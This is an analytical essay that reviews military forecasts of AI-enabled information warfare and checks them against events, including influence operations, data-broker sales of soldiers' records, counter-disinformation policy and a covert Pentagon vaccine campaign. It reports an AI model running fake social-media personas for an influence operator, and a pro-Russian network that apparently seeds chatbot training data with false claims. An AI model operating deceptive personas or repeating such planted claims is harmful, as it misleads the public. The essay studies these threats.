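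AI has mostly made influence operations easier to run. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied DCWeekly, a site with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet. After its operators began using a language model to rewrite articles, they published more, and survey participants found the new articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes operations from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, most of which drew little response from real people.

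Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a more automated case in April 2025. A commercial operator had Claude run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for several clients, and decide when each account should comment, like or share. The software also kept each invented personality consistent. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. The operation used detailed profiles of its fake speakers, whereas the workshops imagined profiles of the audience.

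GoLaxy, a Chinese company, comes closer to what the workshops imagined. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an account of leaked company documents, which describe a system that collects data on individuals, builds psychological profiles and generates messages to suit them. The company had gathered material on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. Goldstein and Benson say the company had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but GoLaxy has disputed their account. The documents are good evidence that someone wanted to build an information disorder machine, but much weaker evidence that it works, because a company has an incentive to exaggerate to its customers and nobody has published a measurement of the system's effect on an audience.

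The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that does not target individuals, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people read them. Researchers suspect that the articles are meant for the software that collects text for chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network in 2025 and found that they repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. A study by Alyukov and colleagues, published the same year, found false claims in only 5 percent of 416 answers, mostly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. NewsGuard's figure is higher partly because the company included questions that someone trying to spread the claims might ask. The 2019 scenarios contain little about this kind of attack, which is closer to the false data in Johnson's "War on Reality" from 2016.

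Both the campaigns and the experiments show that attention is scarce. Researchers can shift opinions when they pay people for nine minutes of attention, but operators have to compete for it and usually can't get it. The evidence on personal data is mixed, since GoLaxy invested heavily in it although the experiments find it adds little. GoLaxy may be wrong about what works, or it may want the profiles mainly for choosing targets. The record is also biased toward the operations that AI companies and platforms catch and report, which may be the clumsier ones.

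### Buying data on soldiers

The scenarios' assumption that adversaries could easily obtain personal data on soldiers has the firmest support. Justin Sherman and colleagues at Duke University tested it for *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), a study that West Point helped to fund. They approached 12 American data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and bought records on serving personnel for 12 to 32 cents each. The data for sale included names, home addresses, health conditions, finances, religion and details of children. Brokers also sold to the researchers when they used a website with an Asian address. The study did not establish whether any hostile state had bought such data.

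Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia went further and used such information on soldiers. Wired reported in February 2019 that they had set up fake Facebook pages and profiles during an allied exercise. For about $60 and without AI, they identified some 150 soldiers, located several battalions and induced some troops to leave their positions against orders. The trial was small and had no comparison group, but it is the nearest thing to a field test of the scenarios about individual soldiers.

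Adversaries were already using tactics similar to those in the scenarios. The Associated Press reported in 2017 that Ukrainian soldiers at the front were receiving demoralising text messages, and in 2018 that Russian hackers had posed as Islamic State militants to threaten the wives of American servicemen.

### Checking the flags

Some of the workshops' predictions and flags are specific enough to compare with events.

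| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **From the 2016 workshop** | | |
| Driverless trucks are commonplace by 2025 | Partly occurred | They carry freight commercially, but only on a few routes |
| An election hack makes people question the result's legitimacy | Occurred | Johnson's own report cites news of Russian hacking from December 2016 |
| The US reverses its net neutrality policy | Occurred | Regulators repealed the rules in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a court struck them down in 2025 |
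| The EU abolishes its privacy laws | Not seen | Stricter rules took effect in 2018 |
| Microtargeting becomes commonplace and unstoppable | Too vague | It is commonplace in advertising, but no event could show that it is unstoppable |
| **From the 2019–2020 report** | | |
| AI generates deepfakes automatically | Occurred | Anyone can now make a realistic video from a typed description |
| Software removes the language errors that give foreigners away | Occurred | Influence operators use chatbots to write and translate posts |
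| An explicit market in data appears | Occurred | Brokers were selling personal data long before 2019 |
| Adversaries target individual soldiers and small units | Occurred | Ukrainian soldiers were receiving such messages by 2017 |
| Targeting of soldiers' families increases | Too vague | There are known cases, but no starting figure to compare them with |
| Implants turn digital information into physical or psychological effects | Too vague | Cochlear implants, which restore hearing, already fitted the description |

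Several of the flags had already happened when the workshops listed them, so they could not have served as warnings. Around twenty of the flags in the 2019–2020 report are only predictions that something will increase, and one, about opaque algorithms, appears twice. Flags are supposed to be irreversible, yet the net neutrality rules changed back and forth for seven years. A group at the 2016 workshop wrote only "November 8th, 2016", the date of the coming presidential election.

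The most accurate guess in Johnson's 2016 report is the setting of one story, which nobody offered as a forecast. The story describes bombings and a nationwide internet failure during the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. At the time of the workshop, the city was bidding for the 2024 Games, and it did not win the 2028 Games until September 2017. The correct city and year do not make the attacks in the story more likely.

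## What the reports recommended and what was done

The three reports list dozens of gates, addressed to everyone from the Defense Department to parents. They give no costs and rarely indicate which action should come first. Some of the recommendations have since become law, but the government has done the opposite of others.

### Advice for soldiers and protective services

The most developed military advice came from the backcasting workshop at the Naval Postgraduate School, from which Johnson and colleagues drew five areas for action. The first is the American "brand". They expect that by 2030 American ideals will appeal less to developing countries, and African governments will buy Chinese technology in deals that don't depend on democracy. America has too few diplomats to make its case, so soldiers become the country's "face" without any training for it. They suggest specialised training,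 more recruiting, and software to make up for the shortage of people.

Under "control of the narrative", one team wanted to be able to "insert an American narrative into any system, at any time". In one of their few disagreements with participants, the authors call this hubris. The military recruits few people who know the languages and cultures of China, Russia, Korea and Iran, and Russia and China are closing off their networks. Those rivals have learned a good deal about America from its films and television.

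The reports propose protecting service members with regulations, training, isolated information networks, and more support for their families, who will also be targets. To counter China's soft power (its influence through culture and trade), they recommend offering competitive alternatives to Chinese products and relying less on physical force.

The last area, disruption and delay, gets two short paragraphs. They propose holding adversaries up while diplomats and lawmakers catch up with technology, but give no example. An example was available, since the Washington Post had reported in February 2019 that US Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", on the day of the 2018 midterm elections. The cut lasted a day or so, which is useful during an election but too short to help in a ten-year contest.

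Johnson and colleagues also want troops to earn a "credential" in telling real content from fake. In the 2024 review by Diel and colleagues, people who had help, such as training with feedback or support from software, identified about 65 percent of items correctly, roughly ten points above the overall average. At that rate, a soldier with the credential would still be wrong about a third of the time, and might be more confident when wrong.

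Lindsay and colleagues ask the military and federal law enforcement to invest in digital defence, human rights and education. Their best ideas are the simplest: a trusted way for staff to report that they are under pressure, a recovery service for victims modelled on how the credit industry handles fraud, and childcare, legal and accounting help at government sites. These measures would be worth having even if targeted persuasion turns out to be weak, because someone with debts or a family crisis is also easier to bribe or blackmail. The Secret Service has not adopted the list. Its chief strategy officer praises the exercise in a foreword but notes that the findings are the authors' alone.

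### Advice for the country

For the nation, the two reports from the 2019 project recommend media literacy, detection tools, watchdog groups, better data privacy, standards for technology companies, and grants for local investigative journalism. Most of these ideas were familiar by 2019. The appendix to *Information Disorder Machines* shows where the stranger proposals came from.

Johnson recommends a mandatory military draft so that people can speak for the military from first-hand experience. The idea comes from a workbook about a teacher in Phoenix who becomes unemployable when parents switch to AI tutors that raise children in rival political tribes, but the group that wrote it wanted a draft to give the country a unified purpose. European evidence on conscription and trust is discouraging. Vincenzo Bove, Riccardo Di Leo and Marco Giani compared men who were just old enough to be conscripted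 before their countries ended the draft with men who were just too young. The conscripts trusted their institutions less.

The advice to "weaponize authenticity" comes from the two workbooks behind "The Authenticity Revolution", in which people buy handmade goods and take the stairs as acts of resistance. Johnson takes this as a reason to use truth as an "antidote" to the machines and a pillar of democracy. But the people in the scenarios use authenticity to revolt against government messaging, and he doesn't explain how a government could adopt it as its own message.

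Johnson and colleagues also propose an information-warfare "Geneva Convention" to redefine the laws of war. One objection, which appears in their summary of August Cole's expert talk, is that the countries experimenting most with these methods may be the least willing to accept limits. Another is that the existing Geneva Conventions apply mainly to armed conflict, and most of the scenarios fall short of that.

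### Defences that double as warning signs

Several of the reports' gates, or recommended actions, also appear as flags, the signs that a threat is emerging. Johnson and colleagues want regulators to push social media companies to deal with fake and inflammatory content, but they also list government limits on speech at media and data companies as a flag. Investment in media literacy is both a gate and a flag. Johnson and colleagues suggest regulations and isolated networks for soldiers, whereas Lindsay and colleagues list control of soldiers' access to social media among the "advanced threats" to watch for. An analyst who saw one of these things happen could not tell from the reports whether the country was becoming safer.

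Johnson and colleagues admit that tighter control of military networks risks shielding troops and their families from views contrary to Defense Department policy, and that nobody can fully control what people see on global social media. The harm may be greater than they acknowledge, because a closed network for Americans would give soldiers like Joe in "Across a Dark Chasm" even less in common with a foreign partner.

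They also discuss a hypothetical law that would make social media companies confirm that a real person is behind each account. This would expose bots, but it conflicts with people's expectation of anonymity, and they note that an adversary could exploit the dispute. South Korea introduced a similar rule in 2007, requiring large websites to verify their users' identities. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down. The theft is a reason for a country worried about microtargeting to hesitate before ordering companies to collect more personal data.

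The hardest conflict is with free speech. Mark Landahl, an emergency manager, gives an example in *Cognitive Defense*, edited by Schwartz (2025) for the Army War College. In February 2023, 38 rail cars, some carrying hazardous chemicals, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Accounts linked to Russia claimed that the response lacked resources because the money had gone to Ukraine, and compared the accident to Chernobyl. Americans also spread extreme claims, but the Constitution protects much of what they said. Officials burned off the contents of five tank cars to prevent an explosion, and federal investigators concluded in 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary. An office charged with suppressing false claims in the first week could easily have suppressed residents who rightly doubted the officials.

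The collection's summary describes the legal framework for responding to disinformation within the United States as uncertain and recommends legislation. Courts have left little room for such legislation. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal officials' contacts with social media companies for lack of standing, without deciding when such contacts become censorship. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds.

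Lindsay and colleagues say they do not want blanket surveillance or censorship, but they advise agencies to watch closely for "politically polarized rhetoric that is intended to undermine public trust" in federal institutions. Plenty of lawful criticism fits that description, and officials would have to judge the speaker's intent.

### Trials of media literacy and early warnings

Teaching people to spot false content helps modestly. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed Americans a short list of tips for recognising false news. The share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32 to 24 percent, and belief in genuine headlines also fell slightly. The tips helped well-educated Indians who took part online but made no clear difference in a rural Indian sample.

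"Inoculation" means warning people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos that did this as YouTube advertisements and quizzed viewers within a day. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percent more often than those who hadn't. The advertisements were a cheap way to achieve this, but someone who recognises a technique in a quiz may still fall for it elsewhere. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed trials of inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, true or false. That would be a problem for an army, because its soldiers also have to believe genuine warnings.

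Labels may be less effective than the reports suggest. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told some readers that an AI had written a policy message. Most believed the label, but the message persuaded them as much as it persuaded other readers. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned readers that a chatbot was biased against their party, the warning had more effect. A reason to distrust the source may therefore matter more than knowing it is a machine.

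The largest effect came from having a chatbot argue with people who held false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had about 2,000 Americans each discuss with GPT-4 a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still down two months later. The conversational skill that makes chatbots a threat can therefore also correct false beliefs, if believers agree to talk.

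None of these trials involved soldiers or a crowd outside a base. If a third of a town believed the videos in "Invisible Force" and training cut that share to a quarter, more than enough people would still believe them to form a mob.

### The Army's turn to information warfare

The Army was moving in the direction the reports recommend before any of them came out. In March 2019, Lieutenant General Stephen Fogarty announced that Army Cyber Command would become something like an "Army Information Warfare Operations Command" by 2028. According to AFCEA's *Army Cyber To Become an Information Warfare Command* (2019), the new command would combine cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. C4ISRNET's *A new name* reported that Fogarty had been telling audiences he would be the last commander of Army Cyber Command.

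In 2020 Fogarty published a three-phase plan with his adviser Bryan Sparling. ExecutiveGov (2020) quotes its first aim as "irreversible momentum" towards an integrated information warfare capability. Sparling is listed as a participant in *Information Warfare and the Future of Conflict*, so the command knew about the workshops. His participation doesn't show that the workshops shaped the plan, whose main idea Fogarty had announced a year earlier. The command could as easily have influenced the workshop.

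The 2020 plan described a new name for Army Cyber Command as still under consideration, according to ASCF's *US Army Cyber Chief Outlines Ten-Year Plan for Information Warfare*. Fogarty's successor took over in 2022, and the command still had its existing name in 2025. The Army's first doctrine manual devoted to information, published in November 2023, is organised around "information advantage". It describes five kinds of activity (enable, protect, inform, influence and attack) and treats information as every commander's responsibility. In 2025 the Army closed its 1st Information Operations Command and was setting up smaller detachments to work with commanders in particular regions.

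### A definition that hasn't arrived

Like "information warfare", the newer term "cognitive warfare" has proved hard to define. In a report on the defence bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon to define the term and explain how it relates to existing doctrine. Station HYPO quotes the committee's complaint that "definitional ambiguity contributes to a lack of strategic clarity". The answer was due by 31 March 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), no public definition had appeared by September.

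In that essay, Robert Green proposes his own definition of cognitive warfare, based on the profiling of personal data, which he says allows an accuracy that mass propaganda could never achieve. The definition rests on a doubtful claim, since personal data added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It would also exclude a campaign that persuaded millions of people with one good argument.

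Bonnie Rushing and her co-authors offer a more useful answer in *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They define cognitive warfare as a contest over human decision-making and would judge it by its effect on decisions, such as how long a staff takes to decide, how often it reverses itself and how fast it recovers. An exercise could measure all of these. Such measures would also detect an attack that changes nobody's beliefs but overwhelms a headquarters with contradictory reports. Neither essay mentions the threatcasting reports.

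### Limits on selling data abroad

The law on personal data has moved towards what the reports recommended. In 2024 Congress barred data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data, which includes membership of the armed forces, to foreign adversaries. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts bulk transfers to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule covers most data only above a threshold, such as precise locations from more than 1,000 devices, but it sets no minimum for data marketed as linked to current or recent government employees, including soldiers.

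This covers much of what the Duke researchers managed to buy, but there are still other ways to get the data. A broker may sell to a buyer in another foreign country if the buyer promises not to pass the data on to one of the six countries, and such promises are hard to police. Sales within the United States also continue. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew a proposed rule that would have restricted brokers more broadly. States can also steal data instead of buying it, and Green's essay lists Chinese breaches of the federal personnel office, the insurer Anthem, the credit bureau Equifax and the hotel group Marriott.

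### Closing the offices that watched foreign influence

In other areas, the government has moved away from what the reports recommended. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut its smaller successor in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in a February 2025 memo that also limited criminal charges under the foreign agents law to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The Blue Chip group had wanted stricter enforcement of that law. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was folding the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other offices.

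Rubio said his department's office had cost more than $50 million a year and had worked to silence Americans. Bondi wanted to free resources for other priorities and prevent abuse of prosecutors' powers, and Gabbard called her center redundant. Critics of the Global Engagement Center pointed to its grant to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that also rated American news sites for advertisers and marked several conservative ones as high risk. The Global Engagement Center replied that its money paid only for work abroad.

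James Rubin, who had led the center, called the closure a form of unilateral disarmament against Russia and China. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) likewise warns that the United States is reducing its ability to monitor and respond to such campaigns. The objection about censorship is a stronger reason to keep an office away from Americans' speech than to stop tracking foreign operators. But defenders of the offices have not shown how much foreign influence the offices prevented, which would be hard to measure.

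One of the flags in the 2019–2020 report was a cut in the State Department's money and staff. The cut came in July 2025, when the department laid off more than 1,300 people. Flags are supposed to be external events, but this one was a decision by the government that the report was meant to help.

### The Pentagon's own campaign

In their advice on soft power, Johnson and colleagues write that the United States does not need "deceitful techniques, such as lies or deep fakes" to counter attacks on its institutions. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the U.S. military had begun using such techniques in the spring of 2020. It used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to tell people in the Philippines not to trust Chinese masks, test kits and, later, the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X. The campaign spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts suggested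 to Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin. It ended in mid-2021, after the Biden administration intervened.

A senior defence official confirmed the campaign to Reuters. The Pentagon said in its defence that it uses social media to counter malign influence, and that China had first spread the false claim that the United States was responsible for the pandemic. Officials had also worried that China was winning goodwill with its vaccines, the soft power problem the workshop discussed.

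Nobody has established how many people refused a vaccine because of the posts. Earlier covert American accounts had attracted little attention. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the research firm Graphika studied a set of pro-Western accounts in 2022 and found that the average tweet received less than one like. But exposure does harm even when the posts fail, and in this case it harmed the American "brand" in an allied country. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the Pentagon had admitted to the Philippine government that it made "missteps" in its messages about COVID-19.

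The Army Cyber Institute's comic *Invisible Force* came out in 2020, during the campaign. In the comic, an enemy state spreads rumours about vaccines.
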